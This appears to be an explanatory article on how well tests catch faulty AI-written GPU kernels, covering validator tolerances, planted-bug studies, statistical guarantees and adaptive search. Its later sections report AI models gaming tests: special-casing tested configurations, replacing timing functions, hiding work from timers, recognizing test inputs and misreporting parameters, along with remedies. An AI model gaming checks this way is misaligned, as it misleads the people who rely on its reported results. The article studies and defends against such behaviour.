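Planted graphs also differ from real ones. In the simplest version, every node has a similar number of links, whereas a few accounts in a social network may have millions. A kernel may handle those accounts with separate code, which tests on these planted graphs would never run.

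### Choosing graphs that expose bugs

Software testers often choose inputs by code coverage, the share of a program's lines that the tests have run. In coverage-guided fuzzing, a tool makes random changes to existing inputs and keeps a new input if it runs a line that no earlier input reached. *GraphFuzz* (Yan, Rigger and colleagues, 2025) tried this on nine graph problems in two libraries, NetworkX and igraph, and detected wrong outputs by comparing different implementations of the same problem. Within minutes, the tool covered 95 to 100 percent of the reachable code, using two to nine graphs per problem. After that, coverage gave almost no guidance about which graphs to try next.

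One of the bugs they found shows why full coverage is weak evidence. A shortest-route program must detect cycles of negative total length, because repeating such a cycle makes a route ever shorter. A cycle of length zero is harmless. NetworkX's version of the Goldberg–Radzik algorithm treated both as errors, because it used "less than or equal to" where "less than" was correct. On one graph it reported a negative cycle when the right answer was a route of length 11. The library's tests included negative cycles but none of length zero, so they ran the faulty line without revealing the fault.

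Random sampling might miss this bug too, depending on how the generator chooses edge lengths. If it picks whole numbers from −5 to 5 at random, the lengths of two edges that form a cycle cancel one time in 11. If it picks decimals with many digits, they almost never cancel, so the program would pass millions of tests and could still fail for a user whose data contains whole numbers.

Yan and colleagues got better results by looking at outputs. For example, when testing a program that finds connected components, their tool kept a graph if it produced a new combination of the number of components and the size of the largest. They measured how quickly each method found six known bugs, starting either from a single vertex or from ten valid graphs. The output-based method was between about 6 and 4,500 times as fast as coverage guidance. Unguided random changes also beat coverage guidance in 10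 of the 12 comparisons, mainly because recording coverage slowed the tool so much. The output-based method beat unguided testing in 11 of the 12, though it tried far fewer graphs. In the wider study, the tool found 12 previously unknown bugs.

These experiments tested CPU libraries, but they support doubleAI's decision to search for challenging inputs. Hamlet observed, however, that passing tests designed to expose failures provides no basis for estimating the error rate in use. Estimating that rate would require a separate random sample of realistic graphs.

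### How WarpSpeed compared with other coding agents

doubleAI gave the same kind of task to three coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI. Without access to doubleAI's validators, they produced correct code in 56, 59 and 22 percent of cases, according to the company's technical post. All of this code had passed cuGraph's own tests. The press release from doubleAI says that leading agents produced buggy solutions in about 40 percent of tasks, which fits Claude Code and Codex but greatly understates Gemini CLI's failures. The results date from early 2026 and are poor evidence about newer agents.

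If doubleAI's judgments are right, the comparison mainly shows that cuGraph's tests are not enough for accepting AI-written replacements, since 44 percent of the Claude Code programs that passed them were wrong. A weakness like this in the tests is plausible given what Yan and colleagues found in other graph libraries, whose tests consisted of graphs that people had made by hand or taken from bug reports.

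When doubleAI gave Claude Code its validators, the share of wrong solutions fell to 25 percent. An agent with a perfect validator and unlimited time would never submit a wrong solution, because it could keep revising until the code passed. Claude Code may have given up before finding a correct program, or the final tests may have included graphs on which it had not tested its code. The remaining errors suggest that WarpSpeed's advantage does not come from the validators alone.

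WarpSpeed's perfect score is weaker evidence than it seems, because WarpSpeed discards every kernel its validators reject and the same validators judge the final result. If a validator misses a certain kind of error, such as 20 people placed in the wrong communities, WarpSpeed could produce kernels with that error and still score 100 percent. The other agents worked without the validators, so they couldn't adjust their code to pass them. The ranking may still be right, since the difference between 100 and 59 percent is large, but the company's own checks can't establish that WarpSpeed's error rate is zero. doubleAI also reports that models tried to game its tests, which is another reason to want a separate judge.

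### What a numerical certificate would require

doubleAI's post gives no tolerance ε, failure probability δ or sample size, and no estimate of how often its validators miss an error. The company therefore reports a verification method inspired by PAC theory, and not a PAC guarantee. Careful testing of this kind can still find many bugs, but a user cannot turn "every algorithm correct" into a limit on how often the library will fail.

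The number of tests is not the main obstacle. WarpSpeed wrote 576 sets of kernels across the three GPU types. To establish with 95 percent confidence that every set fails on at most 1 percent of inputs, each set must pass 936 fresh inputs without a failure (by the union bound, ln(576/0.05)/0.01). That comes to about 539,000 tests. At one second each, including validation, they would take just over six days with one machine of each type running in turn, or about two days with all three running in parallel.

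Deciding which graphs the 936 inputs should represent would be harder, because cuGraph's users analyse social networks, financial transactions, road maps and biological data. doubleAI could publish a separate distribution and certificate for each major use. Customers could also run the final tests on their own graphs, which would remove most of the doubt about the distribution.

The company would also have to estimate how often its validators accept wrong outputs and add that rate to the 1 percent limit. The tolerances for PageRank and community detection suggest that the rate varies a lot between algorithms. For example, a modularity threshold can miss the same small error on every graph, while an exact check of whether communities are connected may miss nothing.

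doubleAI released the code, so other people could run these tests. NVIDIA has an interest in the result because it invested in doubleAI and made the original library. A day after the announcement, Schweiger treated the speed gains as provisional until the community had scrutinized them. As of early December 2026, no one appears to have published an independent test of the rewritten library.

The company has since tested WarpSpeed on a benchmark that it did not write. In doubleAI's *WarpSpeed approaches Speed of Light on Blackwell* (2026), the system took one day to optimize 235 kernels from SOL-ExecBench, which NVIDIA built from AI models in production. WarpSpeed beat NVIDIA's optimized baseline on 90 percent of them and was 2.24 times as fast on average. An earlier system from the software company Cursor had beaten the baseline on 63 percent after three weeks. Using an outside benchmark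 answers the objection that doubleAI wrote the checks, but doubleAI acknowledges that both systems optimized their kernels against the benchmark's validators, and it questions how reliable those validators are. The benchmark covers neural network operations, so its results don't show whether the new graph kernels are correct.

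## Experiments on how often tests accept wrong code

A numerical certificate for AI-written code requires an estimate of how often the validator passes a wrong output. Researchers have measured this for GPU kernels by running the usual validator on kernels they knew or later found to be faulty. Most experiments use KernelBench, a benchmark of 250 machine learning tasks. For each task, a language model receives a working program in PyTorch, a machine learning library, and has to write a faster kernel that computes the same thing. KernelBench runs both programs on five random inputs of one fixed size and accepts the kernel if the outputs are close enough.

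### Why the outputs only have to be close

As in cuGraph, rounding makes a total depend slightly on the order of addition, and fast kernels often change that order so that they can add many parts in parallel. A validator that demanded identical outputs would therefore reject many good kernels. KernelBench accepts an output c in place of the reference output r if

|c − r| ≤ a + b|r|.

The first term, a, allows for rounding near zero, and the second grows with the size of the number. KernelBench sets both a and b to 0.0001 for 32-bit numbers and 0.01 for 16-bit numbers, though some of the experiments used 0.01 for both.

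Even so, the check rejects some sound kernels. In *The Next Frontier for AI-Generated Kernels*, Martínez and Sorensen (2026) tested a textbook kernel that multiplies a matrix by a vector, adding about a million products from left to right for each output. It failed because its output differed from the reference by as much as 53.5. With inputs between 0 and 1, each sum is about 262,000, so the difference is only about 0.02 percent, but the tolerance allows about 26. When they changed only the addition method, using one that tracks the digits lost to rounding, the largest difference fell to about 0.03. The textbook kernel was computing the right function, and whether it is accurate enough depends on the user.

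Five AI-written matrix multiplication kernels failed for a similar reason. By default, the GPU shortened each input from 23 binary digits to 10 before multiplying. All five passed once Martínez and Sorensen turned this setting off, and they would also have passed with a tolerance of 0.001.

### Wrong outputs that fit within the tolerance

Softmax turns a list of numbers into positive shares that add up to 1. It computes e^x for each number x and divides each result by their total. One KernelBench task applies softmax to rows of 393,216 numbers between 0 and 1. Each e^x is then between 1 and e, so the total is at least 393,216, and no share can exceed e/393,216, or about 0.000007. The test's tolerance of 0.0001 is more than ten times as large. A kernel that returns only zeros therefore passes on every input the generator can produce.

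Martínez and Sorensen found that three other faulty softmax kernels pass too. One skips half the outputs, and another stores every value one place too far to the right. The third lacks a barrier, an instruction that makes parallel threads wait for one another, so a thread may read a number before another has finished writing it.

Agarwal, Garg and Singhal (2026), in *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?*, looked for this weakness in the first 60 KernelBench tasks. An array of zeros passes on four of them with the 16-bit tolerance and two with the 32-bit tolerance. Two kernels in their own results had passed this way. One applied softmax to chunks of 1,024 numbers instead of whole rows, so each row added up to 384 instead of 1. They considered it their best result for two days. The other wrote only 0.3 percent of its output and received credit for a 283-fold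 speedup. They became suspicious only because that speed was physically impossible.

Measuring the error relative to the size of the whole output removes this weakness. An output of all zeros then has an error of 100 percent, well above the 2 percent that Agarwal and colleagues allow.

### Planting bugs in correct kernels

Researchers can measure how many bugs a check misses by planting the bugs themselves. Sarkar (2026), in *The Correctness Illusion in LLM-Generated GPU Kernels*, assembled 15 correct kernels and 9 faulty ones, a few of which were CPU programs standing in for GPU kernels. Each faulty kernel had a mistake typical of language models, such as a missing square root. All nine passed a check that used a single input size. Sarkar then ran every kernel on 30 inputs of varying sizes in each of two number formats and compared the outputs with a reference that used 64-bit arithmetic.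 This check caught all nine faulty kernels and passed all 15 correct ones. With one more correct kernel and one more faulty one, it again made no errors on five types of GPU.

One of the planted bugs shows why the size of the input matters. A GPU kernel processes data in blocks and pads the last block if the data doesn't fill it. For softmax the padding should be minus infinity, which adds nothing to the total because e^(−∞) is 0. The faulty kernel pads with 0, so every padded position adds 1 to the total, because e^0 is 1. A row of 256 numbers fills its blocks exactly, so the output is correct, but a row of 3 needs padding and comes out wrong. The kernel failed on 13 of the 30 varied inputs. It failed on 6 of 10 inputs when Sarkar used only awkward sizes, and on none of 10 with only regular sizes.

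Catching all ten bugs is encouraging, but a check that misses a quarter of all bugs would still catch all ten about 6 percent of the time. Sarkar also chose the bugs by hand, so the experiment shows that plausible bugs can pass the usual check, but not how often they do.

Du, Luu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Checker*, planted bugs on a much larger scale. They wrote 124 rules that each make one small change to a program, and applied them to correct kernels for 188 KernelBench tasks. This produced 10,303 altered kernels. Some changes make no difference to the output, so they counted only the 7,384 kernels for which they had found a valid input that exposes the fault. KernelBench's own five inputs missed 1,248 of these, or 16.9 percent. The share varied by type of fault (the table leaves out 22 of the kernels):

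| Type of fault | Example | Faulty kernels | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Minus instead of plus | 3,349 | 8.7% |
| Indexing | Rows and columns swapped | 749 | 14.4% |
| Semantic | Wrong choice between tied values | 858 | 14.9% |
| Boundary | Last part of the data skipped | 1,735 | 22.9% |
| Synchronization | Missing barrier | 400 | 27.8% |
| Precision | 16-bit totals instead of 32-bit | 271 | 78.6% |

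The precision figure is the least worrying because Du and colleagues used a tolerance of 0.01, which is loose enough to permit most of the error from 16-bit arithmetic. A stricter tolerance would catch more of it. Boundary faults account for more of the misses, about 400. KernelBench's sizes divide evenly into blocks, so the code that handles a partly filled block never runs.

More random inputs of the same kind would help little, because the official inputs are all positive. Many tasks include a step that replaces negative numbers with zero, and in some of them a kernel that omits this step gives the right answer every time. More extreme inputs can make tests reject correct kernels. When Du and colleagues multiplied inputs of mixed sign by more than 300, the rounding error of a correct kernel exceeded the tolerance. Tests using their reconstruction of Sarkar's input generator rejected correct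 kernels 107 times, although Sarkar's own version, with different tolerances, rejected none.

Inputs chosen to catch likely faults work much better. One ordinary random input and one chosen for the task together caught 98.0 percent of the planted faults, and 94.8 percent of faults that Du and colleagues had not used when choosing the inputs.

Tightening the tolerance also helps catch faulty code, but it can cause the check to reject correct code. *A Contract-Grade Verifier for LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* (Shah and Shrestha, 2026) cites a companion study in which Sarkar fitted a separate tolerance to each operation and number format. The check then detected 82.4 percent of 2,467 faulty cases, up from 73.2 percent, but rejected 20 of 1,882 correct ones, up from none.

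### Faults in kernels that had already passed

Planted bugs may differ from the mistakes that AI systems make. In *KernelMutate*, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) therefore tested 838 published AI-written kernels. Of these, 548 passed on five random inputs. About a quarter of those 548 (136) then failed with 32-bit numbers on a broader set of tests, which included extreme values and inputs made up mostly of zeros. Another 362 failed only with 16-bit numbers. Most of those 362 rejected 16-bit inputs, which their publishers had never promised to support, so it would be unfair to call them faulty.

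The count depends heavily on what a kernel is supposed to do. Shah and Shrestha audited 2,638 kernels that another system had already accepted. They found at least one violation in 62.1 percent, and 39.5 percent failed a check that involves no tolerance. Of the 1,043 kernels in the second group, 868 broke the rule that if an input contains infinity or "not a number" (the marker for an undefined result such as 0/0), the output must contain such values in the same places as the reference output. Without this rule, the share of audited kernels that fail a check with no tolerance falls to 8.7 percent. A kernel that replaces an undefined value with an ordinary number can hide an error while a model is training, but it does no harm to a user whose data never contain such values.

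*KernelAudit* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026), from largely the same group as *KernelMutate*, audited six validators on 716 kernels and reached a verdict on 569. Of those that a validator had accepted, 52 to 67 percent failed the audit, depending on the validator, most often because they called an existing library routine when the audit's rules required new code. In the two main collections of AI-written kernels, the audit found evidence of wrong outputs in only 4 to 10 percent of the accepted kernels. The validators also rejected 5 to 12 percent of the kernels that passed the audit.

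The share of accepted kernels with wrong outputs is 4 to 10 percent in one study and about 25 percent in another. The two studies used different kernels, tests and rules about which inputs are valid, so there is no single error rate for the usual check. Users would have to measure the rate for their own kernels and inputs.

How often AI-written code is correct also depends on the type of task. In *KernelBenchX*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave five AI systems 176 tasks and tested each kernel on ordinary inputs and on inputs in which about one value in a thousand was 50 times as large. Averaged over four of the systems, 40 percent of kernels for basic mathematical functions were correct, compared with 15 percent for matrix multiplication and 11 percent for fusion, which combines several operations in one kernel. None of the kernels for quantization, which stores numbers in fewer bits,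 were correct, though 42 percent compiled. Newer models do better. In *Are LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Production-Ready?* (2026), six models passed between 22 and 45 percent of the tests on three quantization operations, and every test on the nine easiest operations.

One faulty fusion kernel from Wang and colleagues was supposed to average e^x over a list. It has the same padding bug that Sarkar planted, which is some evidence that the planted bugs were realistic. Suppose such a kernel averages 1,000 values in a block of 1,024. The 24 padded positions each add e^0 = 1 to the total, so the average is too high by 0.024. If the inputs are standard normal, the correct average is about 1.65, and a tolerance of 0.01 allows a difference of 0.01 + 0.01 × 1.65, or 0.0265, so the kernel passes. A tolerance of 0.0001 would expose the bug. If the test used exactly 1,024 values, no tolerance would expose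 it, because there would be no padding.

### What missed failures do to the guarantee

The effect on a PAC guarantee depends on whether the validator misses failures at random. Suppose first that it does, and passes each wrong output with probability μ, independently of the others. If the program's error rate is p, a test reveals a failure with probability p(1 − μ), because the output has to be wrong and the validator has to notice. By the rule for testing a program, m tests without a failure limit this probability to ln(1/δ)/m, with confidence 1 − δ. Dividing by 1 − μ gives

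p ≤ ln(1/δ) / (m(1 − μ)).

With m = 3,000 tests and δ = 0.05, a perfect validator (μ = 0) limits the error rate to 0.1 percent. A validator that misses nine failures in ten (μ = 0.9) limits it to 1 percent, the same as a perfect validator with 300 tests. A tester can make up for random misses by running more tests.

The experiments suggest that many misses are not random. The softmax kernel that returns zeros is wrong on every input, and KernelBench's check misses it every time. Here μ is 1 and the denominator is zero, so no number of clean tests gives a bound. A program may also have some errors that the validator can detect and others that it always misses. Clean tests then limit only the rate of the first kind, and the second kind could still affect every input.

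Using the 16.9 percent from Du and colleagues as μ would therefore be a mistake. The formula would raise the limit only from 0.1 percent to 0.12 percent. But 16.9 percent is the share of faulty kernels that pass, and most of those would pass again on more inputs of the same kind. If 300 of 1,000 kernels are faulty and the check misses 16.9 percent of them, about 51 faulty kernels pass along with the 700 good ones. Nearly 7 percent of the accepted kernels are then faulty, and a longer run of similar tests would remove few of the faulty ones.

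A validator can also miss a bug every time because it contains the same mistake. *TinyMonOS* (2026) describes an operating system and test programs written by AI. Twelve of the project's defects were in the tests. One test wrote values into an array and read them back. A faulty multiplication instruction gave the wrong array position, but the test used that position for both writing and reading, so it kept passing.

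A long run of clean tests is convincing only with some evidence that the validator can detect failures. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) points out that a perfect record may mean only that the inputs were easy or the validator was faulty, and that ruling this out takes other evidence. Planted bugs can provide some evidence about the validator. If it catches 30 out of 30 randomly chosen bugs of one type, the rule for testing a program gives 95 percent confidence that the validator misses at most 10 percent of bugs of that type. The result provides no evidence about types of bug that weren't planted.

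### Checks that need no reference

Some checks don't use a reference implementation, so they can't inherit its bugs. The simplest is to run the kernel several times on the same input and compare the outputs.

In January 2026, Wafer, a company whose AI agent writes GPU kernels, reported that it had added this check after a faulty kernel passed its tests (*Case Study*, 2026). The kernel combined a matrix multiplication with softmax and appeared to be 104 times as fast as PyTorch. It requested 256 bytes more fast memory than the GPU has, but the software that launches kernels didn't report an error, and the kernel computed with whatever values were in uninitialized memory. The correct outputs were about 0.00006 and the tolerance was 0.001, so the wrong outputs passed. Engineers became suspicious because the speed was far beyond what the hardware can do, but the kernel passed all their existing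 checks. They found the cause when they tried a newer version of the launch software, which rejected the oversized memory request. Wafer then added a test that the outputs of repeated runs must be identical to the last bit. This test catches the kernel even with the older software, because the contents of the uninitialized memory change between runs.

Stanford Scaling Intelligence's *KernelBench v0.1* recommends routinely comparing each kernel's speed with the limits of the hardware. This check would catch a kernel that skips most of the work, but not one that does all the work but gets the wrong result.

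Comparing the outputs of repeated runs can also expose errors that a single run doesn't show. In their audit of validators, Li and colleagues found a kernel that was right on its first run and wrong on the second and third. But if a missing barrier corrupts only one run in a hundred, five runs will expose it about 5 percent of the time. A program that gives the same wrong answer every time will always pass. The check also rejects correct programs whose results vary slightly with the order of parallel additions, as cuGraph's do.

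Metamorphic tests compare outputs on related inputs. For softmax, reordering the numbers in a row should reorder the shares in the same way, and adding the same constant to every number should leave the shares unchanged. Rounding still requires some tolerance, but the tester can derive it. Shah and Shrestha test whether a sum changes too much when the kernel adds the numbers in a different order. Their allowance grows with the square root of the number of terms, because rounding errors go in both directions and partly cancel.

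A consistent mistake can satisfy such a relation. One of Sarkar's planted bugs is in leaky ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and multiplies negative ones by 0.01. The faulty kernel multiplies them by 0.1. Doubling the input should double the output, and it does in both the correct kernel and the faulty one.

Other checks test whether a quantity has the value it must have in every correct output. The shares in each softmax row must add up to 1, so checking the sums exposes both the kernel that returns zeros and the one whose rows add up to 384. The kernel that stores every value one place too far to the right passes this check, because each row loses one tiny share and gains another. Reordering the inputs would expose it if the tester measures differences relative to the size of the shares. The kernel that returns zeros passes the reordering test because its output is the same for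 any input order.

These checks therefore work best together, though *LARK* (2026) notes that even stricter tests cover only the inputs that someone tried, whereas a proof can cover all of them. Some bugs also pass every check described here that doesn't use a reference. For example, a softmax kernel might mistakenly double each input. For the inputs 0 and 1, it would return shares of 0.12 and 0.88 instead of 0.27 and 0.73. Its output would still be the same on every run, reordering the inputs would reorder the shares, adding a constant to every input would leave the shares unchanged, and the shares would add up to 1. Comparing the output with a reference would expose the error on the first test.

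## What happens when the search optimizes against the checks

An AI system that revises its kernel after every test result can systematically find gaps in the tests, because each result shows which changes raise the score. Even a validator that never makes a mistake is no protection, because the search can also fit the kernel to the inputs in the sample.

Suppose a tester has 300 yes-or-no inputs and reports how many a program gets right. A generator that can see the inputs but can't work out the answers starts with a program that always says yes. It then changes one answer at a time and keeps each change that raises the score. After at most 301 submissions, its program gets all 300 right, though the generator has learned nothing about any other input. If it had written 301 programs that guess at random before seeing any scores, the chance that one of them got everything right would have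 been 301 in 2^300, which is practically zero.

The same 300 inputs are therefore useless for testing a program built from their results, even though they are excellent for testing programs that existed beforehand. The rule for testing a program and its extension to a fixed set of proposals both assume that the programs do not depend on the sample.

### What each bit of feedback costs

Gallego (2026), in *Gaming Without an Attacker*, relates the damage to k, the number of bits of feedback that the search receives. One bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question, such as whether a new kernel scored higher than the old one. Let each program's score on an input lie in a range of width B, and let the tester average the scores over N random inputs. With probability at least 1 − β, no program that the search submits has a measured average that exceeds its true average by more than a margin of order

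B√((k + ln(1/β)) / N).

Take N = 10,000, B = 1 and β = 0.05. Without feedback, the margin is about 0.02, so a measured score of 0.90 supports a claim of at least 0.88. After 1,000 bits of feedback, the margin is about 0.32, and the same score supports a claim of only 0.58. (The formula leaves out constants. With them, the margins are 0.014 and 0.19.)

The proof first lists every program the search could submit. There is one possible first program. The second depends on the first bit of feedback, so it has two possibilities, the third has four, and so on. With k bits, the list contains at most 2^(k+1) programs. The list doesn't depend on the sample, so the union bound applies to it.

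Each bit of feedback doubles the number of possible programs. The required sample depends on the logarithm of that number, so it grows linearly with k, the number of bits. For pass-or-fail tests with ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, 1,000 bits of feedback raise the number of tests that must all pass from 300 to about 70,000. This holds for every search method, whether or not the generator is adversarial.

Gallego also constructs a search that inflates its score by nearly the full margin, which shows that the margin can't be made much smaller. Suppose that 12 input sizes are equally common in use, and the tester has 48 random inputs. The search takes the sizes in pairs and compares kernels against one that runs at medium speed on every size. For sizes 1 and 2, it submits a kernel that is faster than this on size 1 and slower by the same amount on size 2. Whether the submitted kernel wins shows which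 of the two sizes is more common in the sample. After six comparisons, the search builds a kernel that is fast on the more common size in each pair and slow on the other.

This kernel is exactly average on new inputs, because the two sizes in each pair are equally common, but it scores above average on the sample because every chance imbalance there raises its score. In a simulation, six bits of feedback inflated the score by about 14 points on a 100-point scale. In general, the inflation grows in proportion to √(k/N), as the margin does, so a better proof could improve the margin only by a constant factor. Gallego verified the argument with the proof assistant Lean, taking two standard inequalities as given.

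Real searches usually receive far more than one bit of feedback per round. In Gallego's experiments, the feedback included a speed for each of three configurations. At 64 bits per number, ten rounds can carry 1,920 bits. Since the three configurations are the whole sample, the margin is about 15 times the full range of the score, so the score provides no guarantee. Reducing the margin to a tenth of the range would take about 67,000 configurations, or 530 if the feedback in each round showed only which of two kernels was better.

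The bound covers the worst possible search, and ordinary searches often do much less harm. Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, cite a review of more than a hundred machine learning competitions on Kaggle, which found little evidence of severe overfitting from repeated use of the same test data.

### Kernels that recognize the test

To test ordinary searches, Gallego had three models (Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5) write kernels for 10 scientific tasks and 12 cryptographic ones. In each round, a model received the best kernel so far and feedback on its latest attempt, then proposed a revision. The search kept the revision if it scored higher on the tested configurations. After 10 to 15 rounds, Gallego ran the winning kernel on one held-out configuration with a new size, new parameters or a new data distribution. The instructions required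 the kernels to work for any parameters, and no prompt told a model to cheat.

In 53 of the 65 completed runs, the final kernel was at least 5 percent faster than the starting kernel on the tested configurations. In 16 of those 53 (30 percent), the gain did not carry over to the held-out configuration, where the kernel was slower, less than 5 percent faster, or wrong. If the runs were independent, a 95 percent confidence interval for this rate would be about 20 to 44 percent.

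Gallego describes four failure modes. The speeds in the table are relative to the starting kernel:

| Failure mode | Kernels | Example | Tested | Held out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast code only for the tested configurations | 9 | Special code for polynomials of degree 2, then given degree 3 | 8.1× | 0.90× |
| Wrong results on an untested configuration | 2 | Code for 8, 16 and 32 dimensions, then given 24 | 10.6× | Wrong |
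| Method that suits only the test data | 3 | Method for evenly spread data, then given very uneven data | 6.9× | 1.02× |
| Special code for a held-out configuration that the instructions revealed | 4 | Separate code for each of two listed moduli | 3.9× | 4.1× |

The four kernels in the last row passed the held-out test, so they count among the 37 successes. The other three rows account for 14 of the 16 failures.

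The first example, by Claude Opus 4.7, has this structure, where d is the degree:

```
if (d == 2) {
    // heavily optimized code
} else {
    // correct general code, never optimized
}
```

The instructions prohibited hard-coding the degree. The kernel complies with this rule because it reads d at run time, but it handles the tested value, d = 2, as a special case. Programmers often write a fast path for a common case, and this one would be reasonable if nearly all users had polynomials of degree 2. It is a fault here because the task required general code, and optimizing the general case would not have improved the score.

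Searching the code for such branches would miss some failures. In another task, the same model rewrote a multiplication routine to use more of the processor's fast local storage. The tested configurations needed three copies of the routine in each thread, and the kernel ran 2.1 times as fast as the original. The held-out configuration needed 15 copies, which did not fit in that storage, and the kernel ran at about a third of the original speed. The code contains no condition that mentions any of these configurations.

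The two remaining failures were benign. In both, the starting kernel was already close to the hardware's limit on the held-out configuration, so a real improvement could not show up there.

The leaked configurations were a mistake in the instructions for three tasks, and Gallego tested their effect by having all three models repeat those tasks with and without the hint. With the hint, four of the nine winning kernels contained special code for the held-out configuration. Without it, none of those four model-and-task pairs produced such code, so the hint was clearly the cause. Its effect on whether kernels passed is less clear, since seven of nine passed with it and eight of nine without it. On one task, GPT-5.5's kernel ran at 2.3 times the original speed with the hint and 0.68 times without it, which Gallego takes as a failure that the hint had concealed. But the other two models failed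 that task with the hint and passed without it. With only one run per condition, some of these differences are probably due to chance.

An AI model graded the failures using fixed rules, and a second, independent grader agreed on 15 of 21 cases. When Gallego repeated the run on polynomials, the new kernel was again about 10 percent slower on the held-out configuration, though it had a different shortcut. The 2.1-fold gain from the multiplication routine did not recur.

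The experiment also differs from the theorem, which concerns a search that fits the chance features of a random sample. In the experiment, no tested configuration had degree 3, so even a million fresh tests on the same configurations would not have exposed the slow code. These failures arose because the test distribution was too narrow and the search rewarded neglecting whatever lay outside it.

### Tricks aimed at the test program

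A kernel can also raise its score by interfering with the measurement instead of improving at the task, which is a form of reward hacking. Lin, Modi and colleagues (2026) report in *SOL-ExecBench* that NVIDIA's checks flagged 589, or 14.5 percent, of the submissions that the company's own optimizing agents made to the benchmark. The largest group, 259 submissions, did the arithmetic in a less precise number format than the task required. Another 134 replaced functions that measure time, and 100 moved work to where the timer didn't count it.

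In the notes to KernelBench v0.1, Stanford Scaling Intelligence lists similar patterns, and doubleAI reported three kinds of its own while testing WarpSpeed and other agents. Each pattern has a specific remedy:

| Pattern | Reported by | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Recognizing test inputs | doubleAI | Draw hidden inputs after the kernel is final |
| Keeping answers or other state between runs | doubleAI, Lin and colleagues | Change the input values and memory addresses on every run |
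| Misreporting parameters | doubleAI | Have the tester set or measure the parameters |
| Doing nothing, so that the tester reads the reference's old output | Stanford Scaling Intelligence | Overwrite the output memory before each run |
| Calling an existing library, or writing a new kernel and not using it | Stanford Scaling Intelligence | Record which routines actually run |
| Doing work where the timer doesn't count it | Lin and colleagues, Stanford Scaling Intelligence | Wait for all work to finish before stopping the clock |
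| Replacing the timing functions | Lin and colleagues | Check that those functions are unchanged after the run |
| Using less precise arithmetic | Lin and colleagues | Tighten the tolerance |

Some remedies also exclude legitimate work. To prevent hidden computation, NVIDIA's benchmark bans running several queues of GPU work at once, a technique that legitimate kernels sometimes use. The distinction between a trick and an optimization can also be unclear. Lin and colleagues allow less precise arithmetic if the output still meets a tight tolerance, because some tasks don't need full precision.

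The 14.5 percent includes only what the checks caught, so it doesn't show how many tricks got through. Stanford Scaling Intelligence warns that new exploits appear after each fix and are often harder to detect, and it recommends inspecting any kernel with a high score. For the same reason, NVIDIA requires a person to review every kernel that might become a new baseline.

The problem also occurs outside GPU code. In *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) told three leading models to look for shortcuts in 1,968 command-line tasks from AI agent benchmarks. The models passed 323 of them (16 percent) without doing the work. The 16 percent is the share of tasks an agent could cheat on if it tried, whereas Gallego's 30 percent comes from models that nobody had asked to cheat.

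Zhong and colleagues then automated the repairs. One model attacks a test, a second patches it, and a third tries to solve the task without exploiting the test, to check that the patched version still accepts valid solutions. The attacking model can read the test's source code, which lets it find weaknesses it would otherwise miss. A patch for one task can also carry over to other tasks that share the same test program.

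On KernelBench, this reduced the success rate of publicly known attacks from 62 percent to zero. On Terminal Bench, whose tasks are much more varied, it fell only from 50 to 39 percent. The success rate of attacks made there without any hints fell further, from 39 to 17 percent. The patches also reduced the share of honest attempts that passed on Terminal Bench from 76 to 65 percent. On KernelBench, where the researchers had used a fixed reference solution in place of the honest model, the final patches rejected every honest kernel until another round of repairs relaxed two of the patches.

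The zero success rate on KernelBench comes from 133 repeated attempts at 15 known tricks. It doesn't show how often new tricks would succeed, and the attacking model was still finding new exploits when the run ended. The rule for testing a program would limit the success rate to about 2 percent, with 95 percent confidence, only if the attacks were a random sample of future ones. Patching can also be impossible. One Terminal Bench task asks the agent to overwrite a file several times before deleting it, and the test can't distinguish this from ordinary deletion.

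Copying inputs, monitoring the timer and scanning code are therefore worthwhile, but they only block known tricks, so a tester can't use them to establish an upper limit on the error rate.

### Remedies that restore a guarantee

Fresh samples, limited feedback and hidden inputs that nobody can list in advance can restore a guarantee by making results on the sample predictive of results on future inputs again, as long as the validator and the test program are sound. These measures don't correct faulty measurements, so a kernel that tampers with the timer would score just as well on fresh inputs as on old ones.

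The simplest remedy is to test the program on a **fresh sample** drawn after the search ends. If the program fails and the search resumes, the next attempt needs another new sample, and all the attempts together must stay within the failure probability δ. One way to ensure this is to allow attempt j a failure probability of δ/(j(j + 1)), because these amounts never add up to more than δ. With ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the first attempt takes 369 tests and the tenth takes 770. The generator can use each old sample in full, since the tester won't use it again.

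**Limited feedback** lets the tester reuse the same sample. If the tester reports only whether a program passed every test, and the search stops at the first pass, the only history that can lead to round 100 is 99 failures in a row. The search can therefore submit at most 100 different programs, however good the generator is, and 761 tests are enough. If the tester also named the first test that each program failed, the number of possible histories would be huge, and the union bound would require more than 100,000 tests.

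*Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) gives a method called REUSE for deciding which changes to keep in a search for gradual improvement. REUSE reveals only which new proposal it has promoted, if any, and it sets a stricter standard as the number of possible promotion histories grows. With eight proposals per round, there are about 660 million possible histories with three promotions before round 200, equivalent to 29 bits of feedback. If promotions could happen in any number of those rounds, the possible histories would be equivalent to 631 bits. The standard therefore tightens much less when promotions are rare.

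Sun and colleagues tested REUSE on a model that spent 200 rounds revising a program to classify forest cover. Under ordinary rules, up to 20.7 percent of promotions brought no real improvement on separate data. REUSE made no such promotions in 60 runs, and with 2,000 test examples its final programs improved about as much as those from the best ordinary rule. REUSE limited the feedback from the certification sample, but the model could still learn from a separate set of 20,000 development examples.

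The experiment supports strict standards in general more strongly than it supports counting histories. A simpler rule, which divided the error allowance equally among all comparisons and did not account for their dependence on earlier results, also made no false promotions. With 2,000 examples, this rule was much too strict, and accuracy rose by 2.4 percentage points, compared with 7.0 when counting histories. With 10,000 examples, it did nearly as well as counting histories.

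The Ladder, a rule by Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt for running public leaderboards, limits what feedback reveals by releasing a new score only when a submission clearly beats the previous best. The amount of test data it needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of submissions. Allouah and Duchi prove that this advantage disappears when users can rank submissions by many different combinations of criteria, because many more submissions can then be the best at something. The required data can then grow with the square root of the number of submissions, so a hundred times as many submissions could need about ten times as much data.

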